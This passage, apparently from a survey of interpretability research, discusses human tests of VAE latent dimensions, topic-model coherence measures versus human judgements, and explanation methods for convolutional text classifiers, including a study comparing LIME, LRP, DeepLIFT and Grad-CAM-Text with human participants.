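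With exemplars from dSprites, participants were right 61% of the time for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the ground-truth model. On Sinelines, they did best with the autoencoder, at 81%, compared with 67% for the VAE and 65% for the ground truth. They also rated the autoencoder as the easiest of the three. None of these differences is statistically significant at the corrected threshold, but a researcher who relied on this test might have concluded that the most entangled model was the most interpretable.

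The comments of the three people who thought aloud suggest that people went wrong by matching the image to the most similar group of examples without working out what the dimension did. One called this "blind trust" in visual matching. The autoencoder made matching easy on Sinelines, because its "high" examples sometimes all looked alike, and so did its "low" ones. Matching was hard with true factors such as phase, which runs from 0 to 2π. A wave with a phase near 2π looks almost the same as one near 0, so "high" and "low" examples were nearly indistinguishable. The same happened with rotation in dSprites. A change of frequency is also invisible when the amplitude is close to zero. Accuracy on such factors fell to about the level of guessing, while for shape, size and slope it was close to 100%.

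The layout also affected accuracy. In the traversals, participants were almost always right about vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. The guessing task therefore measured how easily people could tell the pictures apart, which depends on the images and the layout as well as on the model. About 70% of the people who attempted the version with traversals passed its practice questions, compared with 91% for exemplars, so the two sets of published scores come from differently selected groups.

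### Tests since 2021

Few researchers seem to have tested the latent dimensions of image VAEs on people since then, and studies from 2025 and 2026 are especially scarce. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) lists interactive reconstruction among eight techniques for use in healthcare, although Ross and colleagues had tried it only on shapes, curves and digits. The closest later experiments use sliders that control directions found by PCA in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN.

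In *GANSlider* (2022), 138 people rebuilt faces using between one and ten sliders. They were not shown a running measure of distance to the target, because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had watched that number and ignored the sliders. Each additional slider raised the number of actions by about 19% and multiplied the odds of a better interpretability rating by .66. *GANSlider* recommends showing at most three to five sliders at once, but participants always went from fewer sliders to more, so some of the decline may reflect tiredness. The study also compared plain sliders with "filmstrip" sliders, which show previews of the image along the track. Of the 51 people who commented on interpretability, 37% said they preferred the filmstrip and 8% the plain version. Participants needed fewer actions with the filmstrip, but their final images were not significantly closer to the target.

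In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 university students rebuild pictures of wild animals with two interfaces. GANSlider's interface has sliders that apply to the whole latent space. In the new interface, students first chose a neighbourhood of similar images and then adjusted directions specific to that neighbourhood. The new interface was about as accurate as GANSlider's but took more time and more actions. Li and colleagues thought that images made with it often looked closer to the target than the distance measure indicated, but they did not ask independent judges. *LatentVerse* (2026), a tool for analysing latent representations, comes with a survey in which people who have explored their own data report whether the tool helped them interpret the results, so the survey measures only their approval.

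The students in Li and colleagues' study found both interfaces somewhat opaque, particularly where one slider changed several features or two sliders had overlapping effects. Some suggested labels such as "ears" or "eyes". Labels were also the most common request in *GANSlider*, made by 35% of the 78 people who proposed improvements. However, the directions its sliders controlled were selected with PCA for the amount of variation they captured, so a single word may not fit any of them.

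## Topics and sentence features from variational models of text

Participants in the slider studies asked for a word beside each slider. A VAE trained on word counts comes close to providing one, because its decoder has a weight linking each latent dimension to each word in the vocabulary. The words with the largest weights can describe the dimension, which researchers call a *topic*.

### From word counts to ten words

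Topic models are older than VAEs. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003 and treats each topic as a probability distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics. In *Autoencoding Variational Inference For Topic Models*, Srivastava and Sutton (2017) trained LDA as a VAE and introduced a variant called ProdLDA.

One of their datasets was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, with 11,000 training documents and a vocabulary of 2,000 words. The model ignores word order and represents a post as 2,000 counts, most of them zero. The encoder turns the counts into a mean and a standard deviation for each of, say, 50 dimensions, and draws a code h = μ + σε just as an image VAE does. The softmax function then converts the 50 numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

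θₖ = exp(hₖ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

With two topics and a code of (1.4, 0), the shares would be 0.80 and 0.20. A Gaussian draw passed through a softmax has a *logistic-normal* distribution.

LDA's prior over the shares is a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour documents that concentrate on few topics. The formula μ + σε has no convenient counterpart for a Dirichlet, so Srivastava and Sutton approximate it with a logistic-normal. If all K topics have the same Dirichlet parameter α, their approximation gives every dimension of h a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 − 1/K)/α. With 50 topics and α = 0.02, one of their settings, the variance is 49 and the standard deviation is 7. If two dimensions are one standard deviation apart, their shares differ by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, compared with 2.7 under the usual VAE prior, which has a standard deviation of 1. The wide prior therefore favours documents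 that put most of their weight on a few topics.

The decoder is a single table of weights, with an entry βₖᵥ for each topic k and word v. It averages the topics' weights in proportion to their shares and applies another softmax, this time over the vocabulary:

p(v) = exp(Σₖ θₖβₖᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(Σₖ θₖβₖᵤ)

The training objective increases with the probabilities of the words in the post and decreases with the KL penalty. To read a topic, one sorts its 2,000 weights and lists the ten words with the largest weights. Srivastava and Sutton picked five ProdLDA topics at random, and the top ten words of one were "season nhl team hockey playoff puck league flyers defensive player".

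LDA averages its topics' word probabilities, whereas ProdLDA averages their weights, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a hockey topic gives "contract" a probability of 0.4, "puck" 0.5 and "bank" 0.1, while a finance topic gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. For a post that is half about each topic, LDA gives "contract" 0.4. ProdLDA takes the square root of each word's product, which is 0.4 for "contract" and 0.22 for each of the others, and rescales the results to add up to 1. "Contract" then gets 0.47, more than either topic gives it alone. LDA cannot make a prediction sharper than those of its topics, and Srivastava and Sutton attribute some of its poor topics to this limit. ProdLDA remains in use, and *Topic Modeling in New Physics Detection* (2026) gives both formulas in a study of simulated particle collisions.

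No hidden layer lies between a topic and its words, so the list of ten words is an accurate excerpt from the decoder's weights. But it omits the topic's other 1,990 weights, and in ProdLDA a topic's effect on a document also depends on the other topics present. The name "hockey" is a person's interpretation of the list.

Training can also produce many near-copies of the same topic, a failure called *component collapse*. In one model with this problem, five randomly chosen topics were all variations on "write article get thanks like anyone please know look one". Srivastava and Sutton avoided the collapse with a high learning rate and batch normalization, which rescales the network's activations during training.

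### Sentence codes that the decoder ignores

Word counts discard grammar. To keep it, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained a VAE on whole sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Its encoder and decoder are recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and carry an internal state from each word to the next. The decoder predicts each word from the code and the words before it.

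No table of weights connects a dimension of this code to particular words, so researchers mostly inspect it by *interpolation*. They encode two sentences, move from one code to the other in equal steps, and decode each point on the way. When Bowman and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder to interpolate between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", one of the intermediate sentences was "horses are to buy any groceries". VAEs usually do better. In an example from *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (2019), the decoded sentences describe a man jumping off a rock, then for three steps a man sitting on a bench with a red umbrella, and then a woman sitting on a bench in front of a building.

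*Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) describes this smoothness as useful because it helps to combine characteristics of different sentences. Interpolation can show that the codes between two sentences are usable, but because it changes every dimension at once, it gives no evidence that any one dimension stands for tense, tone or subject.

Often the code carries no information about the sentence, so there is nothing in it to inspect. This failure is called *posterior collapse*. In most of the training runs that Bowman and colleagues attempted without special measures, the KL penalty fell to zero, which means the encoder gave every sentence the same distribution, the prior. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that a collapsed model produced the same plain sentence all along an interpolation.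 Changing an unused dimension of an image VAE similarly leaves the image the same, but in a collapsed text model every dimension is unused.

A text VAE with a recurrent decoder can end up ignoring its latent code because storing information in the code increases the KL term of the loss. The usual image VAE predicts each pixel independently given the code, so information shared between pixels has to pass through the code. A recurrent decoder also receives the preceding words, which predict the next word fairly well without adding to the KL term. Early in training, the decoder learns to rely on these words and ignore the noisy code, and the encoder then receives hardly any signal that would help it improve.

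Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies. One starts training with no KL penalty and gradually raises its weight to 1. The other hides some of the preceding words from the decoder, so that it has to rely on the code. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a recurrent model without a code had a loss of 100 nats per sentence. The best VAE that made some use of its code had a loss of 101, including a KL penalty of 2. The penalty is an upper limit on the average information the code carries about a sentence, and 2 nats is enough to distinguish about seven kinds of sentence. When the decoder saw no preceding words at all, the KL penalty rose to 15 nats, but the total loss rose to 125.

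The 2022 work on density gaps finds that later remedies either help little or leave holes in the latent space, which are regions that no sentence's code occupies. It proposes a method meant to avoid both problems. The evidence on interpolation is an automated measure of word overlap, which cannot show whether a person could name what changed.

### Finding the word that does not belong

Topics at least give people something definite to judge. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test called *word intrusion*. A participant sees six words in random order, such as

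violin, harvest, orchestra, composer, cello, concert

and has to pick the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, "harvest", has a low probability in that topic and a high one in another, perhaps a topic about farming, so that its rarity alone does not give it away. If seven out of eight people choose "harvest", the topic's *model precision* is 0.875.

A companion test, *topic intrusion*, checks how the model assigns topics to documents. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then choose the odd one out of four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics and the fourth is an intruder. The score is the logarithm of the intruder's share in the document minus the logarithm of the chosen topic's share, so a correct choice scores 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.001 and the participant picks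 a topic with a share of 0.1, the score is −4.6. Participants found the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop easy, but often disagreed with the model about "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

Chang and colleagues fitted LDA, probabilistic latent semantic indexing and the correlated topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. They used 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and eight Mechanical Turk workers did each task. Until then, researchers had mainly compared topic models by *held-out likelihood*, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it was not trained on. The correlated topic model generally did best on predictive measures like this, but its topics scored worst in the human tasks. Across the fitted models, those with higher likelihood tended to have lower model precision.

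The evidence that better prediction makes topics *worse* is weaker than the evidence that it does not improve them. Each corpus had only nine fitted models. The correlated topic model ranked the words of unseen documents best in five of the six settings, but had the highest likelihood in only three. Chang and colleagues also point out that the correlated topic model's intruders may have come from topics closely related to the one shown, which would make them harder to spot regardless of the topic's quality.

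Word intrusion measures whether a topic makes sense to people, so an accurate list of a topic's most probable words can score poorly. One LDA topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its most probable words, and 87.5% of participants mistook "taxis" for the intruder. Leaving "taxis" out would have raised the score but made the list less faithful to the model.

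### A coherence score without people

Tests with people take time and money, so researchers looked for a substitute and settled on *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). For two words a and b it is

NPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

where p(a) is the proportion of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain a, and p(a, b) is the proportion that contain both. The stretches come from a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia. Suppose that among a million stretches "puck" occurs in 1,000, "playoff" in 2,000 and both in 200. If the words were unrelated, about 2 stretches would contain both, so the pair is 100 times as frequent as chance would predict. The score is log 100 / −log 0.0002 = 4.61/8.52 = 0.54. Unrelated words score 0, words that only ever occur together score 1, and the score approaches −1 for words that avoid each other. A topic's coherence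 is the average over all pairs of its top words, 45 pairs for a list of ten.

Srivastava and Sutton chose NPMI because an earlier comparison had found it closest to human judgement. With 50 topics on 20 Newsgroups, ProdLDA scored 0.24, and the best version of LDA, trained with Gibbs sampling, scored 0.17. ProdLDA's score fell to 0.08 with a standard Gaussian prior, and to 0.016 with the approximate Dirichlet prior but a low learning rate. ProdLDA was also the worst of the five models at predicting unseen posts, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 1,172, against 728 for Gibbs-trained LDA. Srivastava and Sutton also printed sample topics and judged ProdLDA's more coherent by eye.

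Other developers of neural topic models tested them similarly. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined forty papers on such models, including ProdLDA's. All forty claimed better coherence, and none included a systematic human evaluation. Herman had worried about a field that adapts to what its human judges like. These papers relied on a formula instead of human judges, and the studies that had validated the formula used older kinds of model.

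### Where NPMI and people disagreed

Hoyle and colleagues ran the missing comparison with Gibbs-sampled LDA and two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE (an improved relative of ProdLDA) and the Embedded Topic Model (which builds its topics from word vectors). Each model produced fifty topics from 28,500 Wikipedia articles and fifty from 273,100 *New York Times* articles, at the settings that gave it the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people recruited online judged each topic in each of two tasks. One task was word intrusion, and in the other they rated a topic's ten top words as "not very related" (1), "somewhat related" (2) or "very related" (3).

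On NPMI, Dirichlet-VAE was the clear winner and LDA a clear second. People did not reproduce that order. Dirichlet-VAE did better at word intrusion and LDA did better on the ratings, and all the models' averages lay close together, between 0.7 and 0.8 for intrusion and between 2.5 and 2.8 for the ratings. Individual topics could fare very differently:

| Model (*New York Times*) | Some of the top words | NPMI | Mean rating | Found the intruder |
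|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-VAE | inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| Dirichlet-VAE | condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| LDA | bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| LDA | city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often NPMI would mislead a researcher. They drew two random sets of fifty topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested for a difference, first with NPMI and then with the human scores, repeating this 1,000 times. Depending on the task and the texts, between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant on NPMI did not appear in the human scores. A related coherence measure did better, but even in the best case about one difference in five was spurious.

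Jargon is part of the explanation. Abbreviations from company earnings reports rarely appear without one another, so their NPMI is high, while "city" and "officials" appear in many kinds of articles. Participants said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for Dirichlet-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who did not know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose and NPMI generally agreed better with human judgments, but at least one in six significant differences was still spurious.

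The Embedded Topic Model, the only one of the three that uses word vectors, had the lowest NPMI in this experiment, although they had also suspected that models with word vectors would score well on NPMI without describing the documents well. Their reason was that word vectors encode much the same co-occurrence statistics that NPMI is based on.

The human tests have faults too. The topics with "bedroom" and "condolences" correspond to property listings and death notices, two regular features of the newspaper. Someone who knew the collection would recognise both, yet only 23% of participants found the intruder in either. A topic can therefore score low on word intrusion because participants don't know the documents. Neither test measures whether a topic is useful for sorting the documents.

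### Judging a topic by using it

One response was to replace human raters with large language models. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, found that a language model's judgements agreed with people's more closely than existing automated scores did. The agreement was closer on ratings than on word intrusion. Yang, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, instead proposed comparing a topic model's keywords for a document with those a language model produces.

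In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) say the evidence for using language models to rate words is mixed, since older scores sometimes agreed better with people. They also object that ratings and intrusion cover only a topic's top words. Social scientists use topic models to sort documents into categories, so *ProxAnn* tests that use.

A participant first sees fifteen keywords for a topic and seven documents with a high share of it, and writes a label for them. The seven documents are a sample of the high-scoring ones, not simply the top seven, because the very top documents can suggest too narrow a category, such as a ban on one type of rifle when the topic is gun control. In the *fit* step, the participant scores seven new documents from 1 to 5 for how well they match the label. In the *rank* step, they put the same documents in order. The new documents vary widely in their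 share of the topic, and the participant never sees those shares.

The result is Kendall's τ, the correlation between the participant's order and the order of the model's topic shares. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so if the two orders agree on 16 pairs and disagree on 5, τ is (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52. The task is a forward simulation of a unit, and the label is fixed before the test documents appear.

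Hoyle and colleagues applied the test to LDA, CTM (a more recent VAE-based model) and BERTopic, which groups documents by the similarity of their vectors. For each model, they took eight topics from 14,000 Wikipedia articles and eight from 32,000 summaries of US Congress bills, and they recruited at least four people per topic. On the Wikipedia articles, LDA's shares matched people's judgements best, followed by CTM's and then BERTopic's. For some BERTopic topics, the correlation was negative.

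Participants agreed with one another much more on the Wikipedia topics than on the bills. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.71 in the fit step for LDA's Wikipedia topics and 0.55 and 0.57 for the other two models. On the bills it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for all three. Hoyle and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the topics, because α reached 0.80 in a pilot study with clusters built from Wikipedia's own category labels. But the pilot included no bills, so the lower figures for bills may also reflect how hard legislation is for lay readers. For one LDA topic, made up of words like "act", "funds", "year" and "federal", participants gave labels including "Legislative Acts" and "Specific government spending limitation", and they agreed on its documents slightly less than chance would predict.

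*ProxAnn* also refers to an automated version in which a language model follows the same steps. To test whether the model can replace a person, Hoyle and colleagues compared how close the model and a randomly chosen participant each were to the remaining participants. In the fit step, a version of GPT-4o was at least as close as the participant with a probability of 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.65 on the bills. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the probabilities were 0.22 and 0.30.

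Judging which topics are good, as NPMI was meant to do, is harder than scoring documents. When Hoyle and colleagues ranked topics by how well their shares matched people's fit scores, NPMI correlated with this ranking at −0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the bills. The best language model on Wikipedia, Qwen-2.5-72B, reached 0.48 there and 0.22 on the bills. A single participant's ranking correlated with that of the others at 0.41 on Wikipedia and 0.09 on the bills. The language models therefore rank topics about as well as one person does, although one person's ranking is a poor guide on the bills.

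Hoyle and colleagues also note that a stand-in for one person cannot show disagreement between people, which is one of the clearest signs of a bad topic. Their participants were paid English speakers with degrees, not researchers with a question of their own. They were told to give the answers most others would agree with, and were offered a bonus for matching the average ranking. This discourages careless answers, but it may also make agreement look higher than it would be among people working independently. Agreement about the documents also does not settle what to call a topic. Two people could rank the same bills in the same order but label them differently, one as "healthcare" and the other as "medical research", and a study of how donations influence politicians could reach different conclusions depending on the label.

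## Word sequences detected by convolutional text classifiers

A topic is an unordered list of words, whereas a filter in a text CNN responds to short word sequences, called n-grams. It can therefore distinguish "not useful" from "extremely useful".

### One review and ten filters

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) studied networks of the kind Kim introduced, with filters of width 2, 3 and 4. To illustrate, they trained a small network with ten filters on Amazon reviews of electronic products. One review ended "fits perfectly. very well made. nice looking and offers good protection".

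As in Kim's network, every filter slides over the word vectors, and punctuation marks count as words. A filter of width 3 has three slots, one for each word in the window, and the score of an n-gram is a sum of three slot scores:

score = x₁ · w₁ + x₂ · w₂ + x₃ · w₃

Here x₁ is the vector of the first word and w₁ the part of the filter that multiplies it. (Any constant is the same for every window, so it does not affect which one wins.) Max-pooling then keeps the highest-scoring window. These are the winners for five of the ten filters:

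| Class the filter supports | Winning n-gram | Slot scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | . very well | 0.98, 2.17, 2.63 | 5.78 |
| Positive | perfectly . very | 4.13, 0.45, −0.01 | 4.57 |
| Negative | fits perfectly . | 1.34, −0.71, 1.47 | 2.10 |
| Negative | . very well | −0.01, 1.97, −0.55 | 1.41 |
| Negative | looking and offers | 0.60, 0.12, 0.50 | 1.22 |

A filter supports the class for which it has the larger weight in the final layer. In this review, the pooled values of the four positive filters add up to 16.98, and those of the six negative filters add up to 9.21. In a simplified case where each filter had a weight of 0.2 for the class it supports and 0 for the other, the class scores would be 3.40 and 1.84, and softmax would give "positive" a probability of 0.83. The real network also classified the review as positive.

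Each pooled value comes from a single window, so a word outside the winning windows could have changed the result only if a window containing it had scored higher. Few explanations of a neural network are based so directly on its computation. Oddly, though, one of the filters in the table that count as evidence for a negative review selected ". very well".

### Informative and incidental n-grams

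Max-pooling selects a window for every filter, even when nothing in the review matches the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues therefore distinguish "deliberate" n-grams, which are selected because they score high, from "accidental" ones, which are selected because the rest of the review scored even lower. They look for a score threshold for each filter that separates the two.

They run the network on many reviews and record, for each filter, its pooled value and whether the network's decision matched the filter's class. The *purity* of a threshold t is

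purity(t) = (reviews with value ≥ t and a matching decision) / (reviews with value ≥ t)

If a positive filter's pooled value is at least 2 in 400 reviews and the network classifies 300 of those as positive, the purity at a threshold of 2 is 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold for each filter that gave a purity of 0.75. They then set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero and ran the classifier on film reviews. This removed about 44% of the values, yet accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations without harming performance.

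The experiment is a form of erasure, and it could have lowered accuracy. Accuracy over the whole test set did not change, but individual decisions may have, because the original network also adds in the small values. In the simplified calculation above, removing all six negative filters would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.83 to 0.97. An explanation that lists only n-grams above the threshold is shorter and easier to read, but strictly it describes a slightly different network.

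*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) questions whether a high value signals importance. It replaced each filter's highest value with the second-highest, third-highest and so on, and found that performance varied arbitrarily. But a network trained with second-highest pooling could learn filters that suit that rule. Challenging Jacovi and colleagues' result would require changing the pooling in a network already trained to use the maximum.

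### Several patterns in one filter

According to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), each pooled value should ideally "specialize" in one sort of evidence. Jacovi and colleagues found a hint that filters don't do this when they compared the n-grams in real reviews with the highest-scoring n-grams possible. For one positive filter, the top n-gram in the reviews was "still working perfect", which scored 6.42. Choosing the best word for each slot separately gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0. On average across filters, the top n-grams in the reviews scored about 30% lower than the best possible ones.

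A filter can respond to several patterns that rely on different slots. Jacovi and colleagues took the n-grams that scored above a filter's threshold and grouped them by their three slot scores. One filter, from a network trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, had two groups. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", which scored highest in the last slot. The smaller contained "go wrong bringing" and "go wrong pairing", which scored highest in the first two. Yelp reviewers mostly use "go wrong" as part of "can't go wrong", so both patterns signal praise, and the filter is better described as "faceted" than as polysemantic.

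Some slots also exclude words by giving them negative scores. A positive filter from the electronics network gave "is extremely useful" slot scores of 2.30, 3.24 and 3.96, a total of 9.50. In "is not useful", the word "not" scored −3.40, which lowered the total to 2.86, below the threshold. Jacovi and colleagues call such phrases *negative n-grams* and find them by searching for low-scoring phrases that differ by one word from a high-scoring one. A list of the filter's highest-scoring phrases, like a list of a topic's ten top words, would omit them.

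"Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification" proposes describing each filter by its class, its threshold and its groups of n-grams, along with its negative n-grams. The paper did not test these descriptions on people.

### Five ways to select the evidence

It is easy to tell which class a filter supports only if a single layer of weights connects pooling to the output. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) studied CNNs with 150 filters and an extra hidden layer, to which the threshold method does not apply. They compared three existing explanation methods and two of their own, all of which select words or n-grams as evidence for or against the predicted class.

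LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to delete random sets of words from a text, thousands of times, and record the classifier's probability f(z) for each damaged copy z. It then fits a linear model g, which has one weight per word, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

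where z′ lists which words remain and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. If losing "perfectly" typically lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.2, the word's weight is about 0.2. A limit on the number of words keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so that the right answer was known, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. But a linear model gives "not" and "good" separate weights, and so cannot represent a classifier that treats "not good" as a unit.

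Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's weights. It starts with the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ and neuron j contributed zⱼₖ to its value, neuron j receives

Rⱼ₍ₖ₎ = zⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · Rₖ

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero in the usual case. For a neuron with relevance 6 and three inputs that contributed 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the inputs receive 4, 3 and −1. At the bottom of the network, a word's relevance is the sum over the numbers in its vector.

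DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it distributes the difference between the class score for the text and the score for a reference input. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a text whose word vectors were all zeros as the reference. If the score for "positive" is 3.4 on the review and 0.4 on the reference, DeepLIFT divides 3.0 among the words. A different reference could produce different word scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also made versions of LRP and DeepLIFT that select n-grams by adding up the relevance of the words in each.

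Their own Grad-CAM-Text adapts Grad-CAM, a method for image heatmaps. It computes the effect of filter k on the score sⱼ of class j as

Eⱼₖ = |max(∂sⱼ/∂vₖ, 0)| × vₖ

where vₖ is the filter's pooled value and the derivative measures how fast the class score rises with it. Suppose that one filter selected "very well made", with a gradient of 0.8 and a pooled value of 1.5. Its effect is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If another filter selected "well made" with an effect of 0.5, "very" gets 1.2 and "well" and "made" get 1.7 each. The n-grams then score 4.6 and 3.4, and the method shows "very well made" and skips the overlapping one. Since these effects are never negative, a longer n-gram always scores at least as high as a shorter one inside it. Replacing max with min gives the counter-evidence.

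For the remaining method, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained decision trees to imitate the layers after pooling. A tree takes the 150 pooled values, applies a series of tests such as "is value 12 above 0.25?", and predicts the CNN's answer. When a value on the tree's path to a prediction is above its threshold, the corresponding n-gram becomes evidence or counter-evidence, depending on which class the filter correlates with most. The trees for product reviews agreed with the CNN about 85% of the time, but each needed more than 5,500 nodes. A person sees only the n-grams from one path, about two on average. These n-grams explain the tree's prediction, but the CNN may reach the same answer differently.

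### Nine methods and three tasks

The study compared nine methods, including two versions each of LRP and DeepLIFT and two baselines, random words and random n-grams. The CNN classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics.

In one task, participants saw the same text twice, each time with the evidence for one CNN's prediction highlighted, and chose the more reasonable model. Both CNNs had predicted the same class, but one was worse overall. For the reviews, the worse CNN had stopped training after one pass through the data instead of eight. For the abstracts, it had learned from only a few narrow subtopics, such as quantum physics to represent all of physics.

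In another task, participants saw only three pieces of evidence and guessed the class of the document. They scored points for naming the class the CNN had predicted with high confidence, whether or not that prediction was correct, so this task is a forward simulation. The last task used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Participants had to name the document's *true* class without seeing the text. They saw the predicted class, the probabilities and up to three pieces of evidence and counter-evidence for each option.

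A correct answer earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. In the first two tasks, "no preference" scored 0. Each task had 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified, which made 900 questions for the nine methods. The 367 participants for the reviews came from Mechanical Turk, and three people answered each question. For the abstracts, 121 graduates and postgraduate students took part, with one answer per question. The average scores were:

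| Method | Better model: reviews | Better model: abstracts | Predicted class: reviews | Predicted class: abstracts | True class: reviews | True class: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | .02 | −.11 | .06 | .07 | .05 | .01 |
| Random n-grams | .02 | −.12 | .12 | .29 | −.01 | .02 |
| LIME | −.02 | .03 | .69 | .70 | .02 | −.02 |
| LRP, words | .00 | −.03 | .13 | .26 | −.02 | −.06 |
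| LRP, n-grams | −.07 | .12 | .26 | .44 | .08 | .17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | .04 | .07 | .21 | .26 | −.03 | −.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | .06 | .06 | .23 | .38 | .05 | .02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | .07 | −.03 | .65 | .53 | .05 | .06 |
| Decision trees | −.05 | −.13 | .64 | .51 | .10 | −.11 |

### Finding the worse model

On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting at showing which CNN was worse. The participants also hardly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' κ of about 0.05 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the abstracts, the n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both CNNs were right, with scores of .24 and .22, but not when both were wrong.

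Ribeiro and colleagues reported a much better result for a similar task. Their participants compared two classifiers that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One scored 94% on held-out posts but only 57% on web pages about religion, because it relied on words unrelated to the subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". The other was trained on cleaned data and scored 89% on the posts and 69% on the web pages. Most participants picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, whether the explanations came from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words one by one.

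The studies probably got different results because their bad models had learned different things. "Host" is clearly a poor reason to call a post atheist, but a CNN that stopped training early may rely on reasonable words and weigh them badly. Ribeiro and colleagues also had no random baseline, and they showed each participant six documents, while each question in the later study showed one. An explanation can score low in this task and still be faithful, because if two models of unequal quality both respond to "perfectly", a faithful highlight will look the same for both.

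Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also noticed that when two explanations were of similar quality, participants preferred the one with more pieces of evidence. This is the opposite of the human bias towards simpler descriptions that Gilpin and colleagues had described. It worked against the decision trees, because the tree for the better CNN usually selected fewer n-grams, which led participants to favour the worse model. On abstracts that both CNNs classified correctly, the trees scored −.22. The study did not vary the amount of evidence separately, so the size of its effect cannot be determined from these results. Participants also said that they marked down fragments that crossed a sentence boundary, such as "algorithm. In this paper", though neither this nor the preference for more evidence has anything to do with what the CNN computed.

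### Justifying predictions and correcting them

LIME did best at conveying the predicted class, with .69 on the reviews and .70 on the abstracts, followed by Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees. LIME did nearly as well when the CNN was wrong (.64 on both). In one such case, the CNN labelled a positive review of a hip hop CD as negative. LIME's top three words were "not", "bought" and "3", and a participant can guess "negative" from "not". The word version of LRP selected "it", "bought" and a full stop, which is little help in guessing the class.

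This does not establish that LIME was more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to forward simulation applies, because a method could score well by picking any words in the text that people associate with the predicted class. LIME at least selects words whose removal changes the output. The full stop that LRP selected may have contributed to the classifier's score, but it lowers LRP's result on this task because people can't interpret it. N-grams gave LRP and DeepLIFT higher scores than single words did, and on the abstracts even random n-grams (.29) beat LRP's and DeepLIFT's words (.26). Part of a method's score on this task therefore comes from showing people more text.

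Explanations rarely helped participants correct an uncertain prediction that was wrong. All nine methods had negative scores on misclassified texts, from −.25 to −.55, because participants tended to accept the predicted class. When the explanations for the reviews were random words, participants scored .53 when the CNN was right and −.43 when it was wrong, about the same as with most real explanations. Since half the texts were misclassified, a participant who always chose the CNN's class with full confidence would average exactly 0.

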